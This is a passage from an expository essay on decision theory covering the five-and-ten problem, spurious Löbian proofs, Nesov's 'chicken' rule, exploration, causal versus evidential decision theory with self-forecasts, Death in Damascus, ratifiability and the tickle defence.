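Several readers asked in the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), an online version of the same material by abramdemski (Demski's username) and Garrabrant, why the same argument doesn't also prove that the agent takes the ten. Demski answered that the agent's code treats the two bills differently. A proof in favour of the five makes the agent take the five, but a proof in favour of the ten has no effect, because the agent takes the ten only if it finds no proof for the five. To show that the agent takes the ten, the system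 would have to prove that some sentence has no proof. That would prove the system's own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If the programmer swapped the two bills in the code, the same reasoning would make the agent take the ten.

### Why thinking longer doesn't help

More time only makes the agent more likely to find the spurious proof. Rechecking the proof won't reveal an error, because the proof is valid. The agent also can't learn from experience, because it never takes the ten and so never sees what it would get for doing so.

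People can also draw strange conclusions about the options they reject. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the ten and, when asked what would happen if she took the five, thinks "I'd have to be blind!" This does her no harm, because her absurd conclusion is about the worse bill, whereas the program's is about the better one.

Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks at short proofs first and takes whichever bill they show to be better. This agent takes the ten, because the genuine proofs are very short. But the post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem first, shows that an agent can still go wrong if its proofs come from a different search. In the post's example, act 1 pays 5 and any other act pays 10. The agent does whatever a valid proof shows to be best. A separate program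 supplies the proof, and it looks only for a proof that act 1 pays 5 and that any other act pays at most 5. If there is such a proof, the agent does act 1, which makes the proved sentence true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

If the universe must complete a long calculation before it pays out the 10, a non-spurious proof that the other act is better has to follow the whole calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it because the agent never does the act that would start it. An agent that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. If the calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent may make the right choice for a spurious reason. Accepting only valid proofs is therefore not enough, because it also matters which valid proofs the agent finds first.

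Demski says in the comments that the problem disappears if the agent thinks only about its environment and leaves out what it knows about its own code. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that the agent could ask what payoff the universe gives any program that outputs 10, rather than what follows if this very program outputs 10. This gives the right answers when the payoff depends only on the act. But Benson-Tilsen wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves. Suppose the two prisoners from the first section are programs with identical code. Each has to reason about its own code to conclude that they will both confess or both stay silent. An agent that leaves out this knowledge would avoid the five-and-ten problem but could not reach that conclusion.

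### A little uncertainty

No real agent can be completely certain what it will do. Even if it knows its code perfectly, its hardware may fail. This doubt gives every act a probability above zero, so 0/0 never occurs.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that this often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% confident of being in a five-and-ten problem can apply the same spurious reasoning to that 95% case. A conditional probability can also be defined but unreasonable. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent is almost certain to take the worse of its options, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it supposes that it has taken the better option, it must also suppose that it is damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

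Suppose the agent at the table believes that it would take the ten only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that the repair would cost $8. EDT then values taking the ten at $10 − $8 = $2, compared with $5 for the five. This holds however unlikely the cosmic ray is, because EDT evaluates taking the ten by assuming that the agent takes it. So the agent takes the five, and its belief that only a damaged agent would take the ten is correct as long as it keeps reasoning this way.

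The agent needs to know what taking the ten would cause. The conditional probability also reflects what would probably have caused the agent to take the ten, which in this example is damage, and that determines its choice. CDT would ignore the damage, since taking the ten doesn't cause it, but only if someone had already given CDT the right dependency hypotheses.

### Choosing at random now and then

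The agent could instead find out what the ten pays by sometimes taking it. Under epsilon-exploration, an agent takes each act with at least some small probability, whatever it thinks of the act. If it takes the ten in 1% of rounds, it will do so about ten times in a thousand rounds. Each time it will get $10 and find its circuits working, which is good evidence against the story about cosmic rays.

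This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do. Replying to a comment, Garrabrant stresses that the agent has to actually explore. If it only believed that it might take the ten, but never did, its uncertainty would be unjustified. But an agent that tries everything will eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

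Exploration also has a subtler flaw. It shows the results of an unpredictable act, which may differ from the results of the same act as a settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants to hire someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A rare, random theft might go well for the agent, since the interviewer can't foresee it or may not think a one-off theft worth punishing. If the agent concludes that stealing is worthwhile and makes it a policy, the interviewer will see the policy in the code and won't hire the agent.

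A game that Garrabrant describes in the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant makes this point exact. The agent and a predictor each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. The predictor can't foresee the agent's choice, but it knows the probability that the agent will choose heads. It picks heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise. Suppose the agent chooses tails 99% of the time and explores by choosing heads 1% of the time. The predictor always picks heads, so the agent wins only when it explores. From this record, it looks as though heads always wins. But if the agent switches to choosing heads 99% of the time, the predictor switches to tails, and the agent still loses 99% of the time. Its data about heads were accurate, but only for an agent that rarely chose heads. The best strategy is to choose heads and tails with equal probability, which wins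 half the time, but the agent can't learn this from a record of single choices.

### Doing what you have proved you won't do

Garrabrant gives a case where telling the agent to disregard any proof about its own action fails. Two copies of the agent each choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that they will choose alike, so that taking the ten pays $10. By a Löbian argument, it can also prove that its twin will take the five, so that taking the ten pays nothing. If it falls back on the five when its proofs conflict, both copies take the five, as the second proof implied. The agent disregards every proof about itself but gets the same information from a proof about its twin.

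Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that prevents such proofs from existing. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

The rule works if the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Suppose the system proved that the agent won't take the ten. The agent would find the proof and take the ten, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore can't prove that the agent won't take the ten. For the same reason, it can't prove that the agent won't take the five, so the agent never has to carry out its threat.

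This also blocks the spurious proof. The system can prove that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10. If the system could also prove that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0, then it could prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which it can't. The derivation above now fails at step 3, because a proof of P would yield a proof that the agent won't take the ten, and the agent would respond by taking it. Only the non-spurious proofs are left, so the agent takes the ten.

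If you trust the system the agent uses to choose, you can predict all of this. But the system itself can't prove that the agent takes the ten. If it could, it would also prove that the agent won't take the five, and the agent would then take the five.

A commenter objected that no agent can act contrary to its own code, so it makes no sense to speak of an agent that sees it will take the ten and then takes the five. Nesov answered that the response to a prediction is part of the code. An agent that examines itself needs a response ready for every result the examination might give, even though at most one will come up. If its response to "you will take the ten" is to take the five, it is still following its code, and that response ensures that an accurate examination never produces that result. Bob, who refuses to do what the machine predicts, responds the same way, but to announcements rather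 than proofs.

### Agents that know their own search order

Benson-Tilsen proved a more general result about agents of this kind that know too much about themselves. The agent has a finite list of acts, and its payoff depends only on which one it does. For each act, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and asks an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly, whether the system can prove "if I do this act, I get this payoff". It records the first provable payoff. Once it has done this for every act, it does the act with the highest recorded payoff. The agent knows its own code, including the order in which it tries the payoffs, and it doesn't follow Nesov's rule.

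By assumption, the system can always prove the true payoff. Suppose the agent records a false payoff for some act. Then the system can prove two different payoffs for that act, so it can also prove that the agent won't do it. From that, it can prove any payoff for the act, including the first one the agent asks about. So for each act, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff it tries.

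With two acts and no ties, the agent takes the worse act if the first payoff it tries for the better act is lower than both the true payoff of the worse act and the first payoff it tries for the worse act. Suppose the system proves that the agent won't do the better act. The agent then records that low first payoff for the better act. For the worse act it records one of the other two payoffs, both of which are higher, so it does the worse act. So if the system proves that the agent won't do the better act, the agent won't do it, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

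For the two bills, if ties go to the ten, the theorem gives these choices:

| First payoff tried for the five | Tries 0 first for the ten | Tries 5 first for the ten | Tries 10 first for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the ten | takes the ten | takes the ten |
| 5 | takes the five | takes the ten | takes the ten |
| 10 | takes the five | takes the ten | takes the ten |

In the top row, the agent takes the better bill but also proves that the five pays nothing, which is just as spurious.

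Many search orders do no harm in this example, but an agent that doesn't yet know the true payoffs can't tell which ones. Benson-Tilsen shows that only one strategy guarantees the best act whatever the payoffs are. For every act, the agent must first try a payoff at least as high as any possible payoff. If it starts lower for some acts, another act might pay more than the lowest of these starting payoffs. The agent would then never do the act with the lowest starting payoff, even if that act paid far more than all the others.

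This strategy is Nesov's rule in another form. Suppose the agent starts every list with infinity. If the system proved that the agent wouldn't do some act, the agent would record an infinite payoff for that act. It would then have to choose an act that the system had proved it wouldn't do. A sound system can't prove something false, so this never happens, and the agent records only true payoffs.

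Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT with the same protection. It considers the outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome under consideration. They point out that this works only when the procedure is evaluating its own choice. Suppose it is instead evaluating a program that always outputs "Low", where "High" would pay 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. The procedure can prove that the program never outputs "Med", so it can also prove that if the program outputs "Med", the best outcome follows. It may therefore report that "Med" is the program's best policy. If the procedure were evaluating its own choice, it would then choose "Med" and contradict the proof that "Med" is never chosen, but the program still outputs "Low".

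Benson-Tilsen has reservations about Nesov's rule, because an agent that follows it seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It isn't clear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. Garrabrant adds that the rule was designed for systems that draw every consequence of what they prove. An agent that misses some of these consequences might never prove "I take the five" but still prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2", and so complete the Löbian argument.

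It is also hard to extend the rule to probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to immediately do any act with probability 0. According to Benson-Tilsen, under one way of assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal, which is smaller than every positive real number. That avoids 0/0, but as the cosmic-ray example shows, a tiny probability doesn't ensure that the agent predicts the act's consequences sensibly.

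Benson-Tilsen calls the theorem "some small evidence" that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge. This is fair, since the result covers only simple agents in a fully known world. But at least in these models, an agent can't choose reliably if it can deduce its own action first. Telling it to disregard the deduction isn't enough, so the designer has to prevent the deduction. Levi thought that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility, and Nesov's rule forces a program's proof system to leave each option open.

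People don't seem to need such a rule. Hieronymi's prospective parent is certain she will adopt, but can still think clearly about what her life would be like if she didn't. Demski and Garrabrant take this as a sign that human decision-making does something that formal models don't yet capture. One commenter suspected that when he imagines an act he won't choose, he is "selectively blind" to the fact that he won't choose it. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition and said the difficulty is formalising the right kind of blindness.

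## How do causal and evidential decision theory use a forecast of one's own choice?

An agent that can't deduce its own action may still have a credence about it. With the two bills, this credence makes no difference to the choice, because each bill is worth the same whatever the agent expects to do. In other cases, someone who follows CDT will choose an option if she expects to choose it and a different one if she doesn't.

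Suppose you may take one of two closed boxes, A or B. Yesterday, a predictor who is never wrong foresaw which one you would take. If she foresaw that you would take A, she put $10 in A and left B empty. If she foresaw B, she put $100 in B and left A empty. You know these rules, but she hasn't told you what she foresaw. This is a variant of the philosopher Brian Skyrms's "nice demon" case.

Let p be your credence that you will take A. The predictor is never wrong, so p is also your credence that there is $10 in A, and 1 − p is your credence that there is $100 in B. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes, so for CDT

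U(A) = 10p

U(B) = 100(1 − p)

A has the higher expected utility when 10p is greater than 100(1 − p), which means when p is above 10/11, or about 91%.

| Credence that you will take A | U(A) | U(B) | Choice under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.50 | 5.00 | A |
| 10/11 | 9.09 | 9.09 | tie |
| 0.85 | 8.50 | 15.00 | B |

If you start out 95% confident that you will take A, you take A and get $10. This forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes true at least partly because you believe it. If you start out 85% confident, you still think you will probably take A, but CDT favours B, so you take B and get $100.

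The 95% might come from your record. Suppose you have faced this choice 20 times and taken A 19 times. If you base your credence on that record, you take A again, which makes it 20 times out of 21. You could go on collecting $10 indefinitely, even though you would find $100 in B on any day you took it.

Your forecast of your own choice affects the calculation only through your credences about what is in the boxes. You reason that you will probably take A, so the predictor probably put the money in A, which makes A the better box to take. This isn't the fallacy of concluding that you should take A merely because you probably will.

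An EDT agent avoids this problem. Conditional on taking A, it gets $10, and conditional on taking B, it gets $100. So V(A) is 10 and V(B) is 100, however confident the agent is that it will take A. But if it is already certain of taking A, V(B) is undefined.

### Death in Damascus

CDT can make a forecast come true in the box case, but it makes every confident forecast false in a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) retells their story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death says he is coming for the man tomorrow, and the man flees to Aleppo that night. Death finds him there, because their appointment had always been in Aleppo.

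Death filled in his appointment book weeks ago, using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if he is in the city that the book names, and otherwise he lives. Suppose that survival is worth 10 and death 0, that the predictions are perfect (for simplicity), and that the man's credence that he will flee is f. Under CDT, fleeing is worth 10(1 − f) and staying is worth 10f. He should therefore stay if he expects to flee, and flee if he expects to stay. Each forecast is self-defeating, because believing it and acting on that belief makes it false. He has a reason to change his mind unless f is exactly one half.

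Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, looks at a version in which the journey costs 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death's predictions are 99% reliable, then V(stay) = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and V(flee) = 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9. A follower of EDT stays, because he will almost certainly die either way and staying saves him the journey. He reaches this answer whether or not he thought he was likely to flee.

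Under CDT, the two acts are equally good when the man's credence that Death is in Aleppo is 45%, since 10 × 0.45 and 9 × 0.55 − 0.45 both equal 4.5. His credence that he will flee is then also about 45%. Khan gives 47.4%, which is about the result if the journey lowers his payoff only when he survives.

### Choices that survive being made

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, proposed a test for choices of this kind in the 1980s. An agent should judge an act both by her present beliefs and by the beliefs she would have after deciding to do it. If she would then prefer to do something else, the decision is not ratifiable.

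Joyce gives a version of this test for CDT. Let U(B || A) be the expected utility that the agent would assign to B once she had irrevocably decided on A. Then A is causally ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

U(A || A) ≥ U(B || A)

In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to one-box is 99% confident that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 to her and two-boxing $991,000, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If she has decided to two-box, two-boxing is worth $11,000 and one-boxing $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey hoped the ratifiability test would make EDT recommend two-boxing here, as CDT does.

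The test doesn't help you get the $100, however, because both choices are ratifiable. Once you have decided on A, you are sure that A contains $10 and B is empty, so you don't want to switch. If you have decided on B, you don't want to switch either. In Death in Damascus, neither choice is ratifiable, so a rule that forbids unratifiable choices would forbid both of the man's options.

In a 2007 example from the philosopher Andy Egan, a self-forecast can lead someone who follows CDT to do what the forecast says she won't. Joyce adds numbers to the example. You have a gun aimed at a bad king. Killing him is worth 10 to you, missing is worth −10 because he will have you tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else.

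Your initial credence that you have the lesion is 30%, so under CDT shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and you should shoot. But 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, so once you have decided to shoot, shooting is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5. If you decide not to shoot, your credence in the lesion drops to 12.5%, and shooting is worth 7.5. Neither choice is therefore ratifiable. You also had a case for shooting only because you initially thought it 72% likely that you wouldn't shoot.

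Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to shoot, and that CDT is therefore wrong. *Egan and Agents* discusses a related example of his, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. At first he thinks he is probably not a psychopath, so under CDT he should press it. Lewis had compared followers of EDT to ostriches, because they avoid bad news without making anything better. *Egan and Agents* applies the comparison to CDT instead, because Paul ignores the evidence that pressing the button would give him that he is a psychopath and so about to die.

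### Deliberating until nothing changes

Several defenders of CDT reply that someone who shoots for this reason has stopped thinking too soon. They draw on Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an agent repeatedly revises her credences about her own acts. At each stage she works out the value of the status quo, which is the average utility of her acts, weighted by her credence that she will do each one. She then becomes more confident that she will do the acts that are better than the status quo and less confident about those that are worse. One rule of this kind is

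new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / U(status quo)

Suppose you start with a credence of 0.95 that you will take box A. The status quo is worth 0.95 × 9.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.275, so your new credence is 0.95 × 9.5 / 9.275, or about 97%. After another round it is over 99%. If you start at 85%, your credence falls to 76%, then 51%, then 10%, then 0.1%. Under this rule, each round squares the odds on A and divides the result by ten. Odds of exactly ten to one, a credence of 10/11, stay the same, but any higher credence rises towards 1 and any lower one falls towards 0. Thinking longer therefore makes the 95% agent surer that she will take A and doesn't reveal her mistake.

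In Death in Damascus, deliberation has the opposite effect. In the version with perfect predictions and no travel cost, a man who follows the same rule reaches a credence of one half in a single step, unless he starts out certain. Armendt notes that under other rules he may go back and forth for a while before he settles. Once he settles, he is in equilibrium, meaning his evaluations of his acts give him no further reason to revise his credences. The two cities then look equally good to him, and he has to break the tie somehow.

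Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, because she never has the wrong credences to begin with. The step-by-step story only serves to show that the equilibrium exists. He also identifies the man's state of mind with a mixed act, so if the man acts while 50% confident that he will choose each city, he performs a 50–50 mixture of the two choices.

Joyce allows that the agent may start out of equilibrium, but he sets two conditions on when she may act, which he calls Full Information and Belief in Rationality. Full Information requires her evaluations to take in all her available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause, including evidence about what she is going to do if it bears on those effects. Belief in Rationality requires that she be able to act on her evaluations while being confident that she will do what they rank highest.

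Someone who shoots straight away in Egan's example violates both of Joyce's conditions. She has noticed that she favours shooting, which is evidence that she has the lesion, but she hasn't taken it into account. Her reason for shooting also depends on her being unlikely to shoot. She meets them both only when her credence in the lesion is exactly 50%, and then shooting and refraining are both worth 0.

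Her credence that she will shoot depends on which of her other beliefs she keeps fixed. If she keeps believing that 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, and 12.5% of those who refrain do, she ends up 60% confident that she will shoot. If she instead assumes that 70% of people with the lesion shoot, that 10% of people without it do, and that she is no exception, she ends up 40% confident. Joyce leans towards the 40% answer but has no decisive argument for it.

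During deliberation, Joyce treats these credences as predictions of what the agent will do, but at equilibrium he takes them to measure how strongly she leans towards each act. A woman with 40% credence that she will act leans towards refraining, but neither choice would be irrational. Joyce accepts that she will regret either choice, because a person with no ratifiable option can't avoid regret by choosing better.

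Armendt thinks CDT doesn't need these further conditions. In his view, CDT gives the right ranking for the agent's beliefs at each moment, and she may have good reasons to act before she reaches equilibrium, since thinking takes time. If she can see that more thought would only lead to a tie, he suggests that she just pick an option. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* still describes the right response to purely unstable decisions as an open problem.

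None of this helps the person who begins 95% confident of taking A. She ends her deliberation certain that she will take A, she has used all her evidence, and A is the best act given her beliefs, so she meets both of Joyce's conditions. Joyce also holds that a free agent may ignore evidence about what she is about to choose. She could therefore set aside her record and decide to take B, and B would then be the best act given her beliefs. But CDT gives her no reason to do this, because at 95% switching to B looks like giving up $9.50 for $5.

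### Learning by trial and error

An agent can end up in the same position without any explicit belief about its own choices. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts and comes to favour those that have brought the highest rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such programs where the reward depends on the program's policy as well as its act. A policy here can be probabilistic, such as taking A 90% of the time.

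Their example is self-driving cars, where an occasional experiment can mislead just as the would-be security guard's rare thefts can. Careful driving might do very well when tried on randomly chosen days, but if a company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people will learn that they can cut in front of these cars.

Bell and colleagues consider programs that keep an estimate of how much each act pays. Their main theorem makes two assumptions:

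1. In the long run, the program almost always takes an act with the highest estimate.
2. If its policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy.

They show that if the program's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that every act the policy ever selects has the highest expected reward, given that the program is following that policy. Otherwise another act would have a higher expected reward, and a program with accurate estimates would switch to it. The estimates for unused acts become accurate only if the program keeps trying those acts occasionally. A program that stops exploring can settle on any policy that always selects the same act, including one-boxing.

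In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 if the predictor expects it and 0 otherwise, and two-boxing always pays 5 more. The predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability as the program's policy gives it. Always one-boxing therefore pays 10, the most any policy can achieve. But a program that usually one-boxes will find that two-boxing, on the rare occasions it tries it, pays almost 15 on average, because the predictor is nearly sure to expect one-boxing. The program then switches to two-boxing, and the predictor comes to expect this. The only policy the program can settle on is to two-box every time, which pays 5, the lowest average reward of any policy.

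Suppose a program faces the $10 and $100 boxes many times, and the predictor knows its probabilities but not its individual choices. Three policies are then ratifiable: always take A, always take B, or take A with probability 10/11. Bell and colleagues also find three in a coordination game with the same structure. A program that takes A 95% of the time will earn an average of $9.50 when it takes A and $5 when it takes B. These figures match the table above, and the program will conclude from them that A is better. Removing an agent's beliefs about itself would therefore not be enough to stop it from favouring A, because the predictor's response to its habits has the same effect.

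The theorem does not show that a program will settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that always takes the act with the highest estimate, apart from increasingly rare experiments, can't settle on a 50–50 policy, so it never settles. Another common type of program chooses acts with higher estimates more often, without always choosing the highest. Bell and colleagues simulated this type in a version of the problem where dying in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. When they reduced its randomness slowly enough, it reliably reached the ratifiable policy, which is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. But they constructed another problem, with three acts, in which such a program almost surely never settles, even though a ratifiable policy exists.

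### The tickle defence

An agent who follows EDT gets the $100 because taking B is evidence that the money is in B. But some philosophers argue that an agent who knows herself well gets no such evidence from her acts, and that EDT and CDT therefore recommend the same choice.

*Egan and Agents* uses the philosopher Huw Price's example of a chocolate lover named Coco. A certain bodily state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, but the chocolate itself does no harm. Eating chocolate is a sign of a coming migraine, so EDT seems to imply that Coco should not eat any. But suppose the state works by giving people a craving, which Coco can feel, and 80% of people with the craving get a migraine whether or not they eat chocolate. Once Coco notices the craving, he knows that his risk of a migraine is 80%. Eating the chocolate tells him nothing more about that risk, so EDT allows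 him to eat it.

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that this kind of reasoning always works for a rational agent. Khan sets out the argument in symbols. Let A be an act, such as two-boxing, and let S be the state that matters, such as the presence of the million. Let C be a common cause of both, such as the features of the agent's mind that the predictor examined.

1. A rational agent acts on her beliefs and desires, so C can influence her act only by influencing those.
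2. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires. Given T, the presence or absence of C makes no difference to how likely the act is: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
3. If she knows T, then P(T) = 1, so P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
4. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A).
5. The act was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C, so now P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

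EDT therefore gives each state the same weight for both acts, just as CDT does. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows her inclination might be 99% or 1% confident that the million is there. Either way, her confidence doesn't depend on what she does next, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

This argument is called the tickle defence, after an imaginary tickle in your little finger that you feel only when the million is in the box. Eells's description T is a "metatickle". In Jeffrey's version, which does not need a common cause, an agent acts on her credences at the end of deliberation, when she has already anticipated her choice and can learn little more from the act.

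The defence has an awkward consequence for the $10 and $100 boxes. Suppose the predictor is imperfect and works by detecting your inclination, and you know that you are inclined to take A. You are then confident that A contains $10 and B is empty, whichever box you take, so EDT now favours A, as CDT does. The self-knowledge that was supposed to correct EDT in Newcomb's problem costs you $90 here. With a perfect predictor this can't happen unless you are certain of taking A, because if you took B against your inclination, she would have foreseen that too.

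Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. They may not know exactly what they want, or something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices.

### Can deliberation make EDT two-box?

Another objection, from Skyrms, is that an agent who follows EDT may never reach the self-knowledge Eells and Jeffrey describe, even if their assumptions are granted. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains this objection and offers an answer.

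Let g be the difference between the agent's credence that the million is there if she one-boxes and her credence that it is there if she two-boxes. For EDT,

V(one-box) − V(two-box) = 1,000,000g − 1,000

One-boxing is better when g is above 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. Skyrms assumed that g is large when the agent is undecided and shrinks to zero as she becomes certain which act she will choose, because by then she knows her own inclinations.

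Suppose she begins undecided. One-boxing looks much better, so she becomes more confident that she will one-box, and g shrinks. When g reaches 0.001, the two acts are equally good and her confidence stops rising. If it rose any further, g would fall below 0.001, two-boxing would look better, and her confidence would fall again. She therefore remains nearly sure that she will one-box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She settles on two-boxing only if she was already close to certain of it when she began.

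Huttegger answers that she has no good reason to stop there. Even though the two acts are tied, her act is still evidence about the box, so she can still learn by examining her attitudes. In his model, g keeps shrinking as long as it is above zero, whatever the agent currently thinks of the acts. She may lean towards one-boxing at first, but g eventually falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes the better act, and she ends up certain that she will two-box. This doesn't depend on the exact speed of either process, so it holds for a wide range of models.

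This argument depends on the agent being able to find out everything the predictor knew about her. If she thinks the predictor understands her better than she ever will, g may stay well above 0.001, and she may one-box. Huttegger says that an agent acts "with integrity" when her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts. He says this agent doesn't expect to act with integrity, because she thinks hidden factors also influence what she does. He therefore claims only that EDT and CDT agree for agents who act with integrity.

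This is a serious restriction, because people often have habits that their friends can see better than they can. Huttegger replies to Lewis that we should compare the two theories at their best, in agents who can follow them. That is a reasonable comparison, but someone who knows she isn't such an agent still has to choose.

Khan shows that the agreement doesn't extend to Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, once the act is no longer evidence, two-boxing is better by $1,000 however confident the agent is that the million is there. In the version of Death in Damascus where travelling lowers the payoff by 1, the man should then stay if he thinks it more than 45% likely that Death is in Aleppo, and flee if he thinks it less likely. His choice depends on his credence when his act stops being evidence, which depends on how his self-knowledge grew. Deliberation leaves a follower of CDT torn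 between the cities, while a follower of EDT may end up firmly committed to one. Khan concludes that EDT and CDT can agree here only with further, questionable assumptions about the process.

### Does EDT mismanage the news?

If the tickle defence fails for some agents, Lewis's complaint that EDT is a policy of managing the news still applies to them. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the complaint but think Newcomb's problem is a poor way to prove it. Some other theories also recommend one-boxing, for reasons unrelated to managing the news. In functional decision theory, the agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer, including when the predictor ran it. In cohesive decision theory, she does what she would have wanted, at the start of her life, to bind herself to do, which is close to the standpoint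 of the updateless theories.

They also aren't much troubled by a case where EDT has you pay to stay ignorant. Suppose that, before you choose in Newcomb's problem, the experimenters will show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay them a dollar. If you see inside, you will two-box whatever you see, and the predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty. If you don't see inside, EDT has you one-box, and you will probably get the million. So EDT has you pay. The dollar stops you from making a later choice that you now think is bad, so paying it is less odd than it may look.

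Kidnappers have flipped a fair coin. If it landed heads, they will free their prisoner, John, and if it landed tails, they will torture him. Before he finds out, he goes through two rounds in which he sees a red or a green light. The light is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay a dollar to make sure that any later light is red. Paying doesn't change whether he is tortured, because the coin has already decided that. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He is now looking at a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

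EDT recommends that John pay because paying makes a red light slightly weaker evidence of torture. Suppose there are 200 prisoners and the coin lands tails for half of them. If none of them pays, the prisoners facing torture see 180 red lights altogether and the others see 20, so a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If they all pay whenever they see red, the prisoners facing torture see 189 red lights and the others see 29, so the chance is 189/218, or about 87%. John would gladly give up a dollar for this lower chance. But the kidnappers torture 100 prisoners in both cases, and the payments only add red lights.

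This calculation assumes that seeing a red light now can change John's credence about the coin in the ordinary way. On a minority view of how people should reason when they don't know what time it is, he learns only that he sees red at least once, and EDT then gives him no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. The main views then all give 90% and 87%.

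The case also counts against a popular argument for EDT, that people who one-box end up richer. Prisoners who pay are no less likely to face torture than those who don't, and they are a dollar or two poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein consider the case a more convincing objection to EDT than Newcomb's problem, partly because it needs no extraordinary predictor, only John's prediction that he would make the same choice in the other round.

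They argue that the tickle defence can't help John, because what matters is his actual choice in the other round, not any inclination he might notice in himself. A ratifiability requirement would probably change EDT's answer, but they reject such requirements because these sometimes rule out every option. They also say that John need not be certain of choosing the same way twice, but he does have to treat his present choice as evidence about the other one. If he already knew that he pays 70% of the time when he sees red, and that each choice is independent of the other, paying now would give him no evidence about the other round, and under EDT he would keep his dollar.

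## What happens when a predictor tells the agent what it will do?

Suppose the forecaster at the table can foresee how you would react to anything she might tell you. She announces which bill you will take, but only if her announcement will come true. With two bills there are two possible announcements, and so there are four response patterns:

| Response pattern | After hearing "five" | After hearing "ten" | Accurate announcements |
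|---|---|---|---|
| Always five | take the five | take the five | "five" |
| Always ten | take the ten | take the ten | "ten" |
| Comply | take the five | take the ten | "five" and "ten" |
| Defy | take the ten | take the five | none |

The same table works for any two acts. With three acts there are 27 patterns, and in eight of them the forecaster cannot make an accurate announcement.

If you do whatever the forecaster predicts, she can get you to take the five without lying, because "you will take the five" becomes true once you hear it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a powerful predictor can control an agent in this way, by choosing which of the accurate forecasts to reveal. But she has a choice of forecasts only because you comply, and you can choose how you respond to them. If you would take the ten whatever you heard, "ten" is the only accurate forecast she can give you. If you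 would do the opposite of what she predicted, a forecaster who is never wrong can't tell you her forecast.

### Forecasts that the agent can falsify

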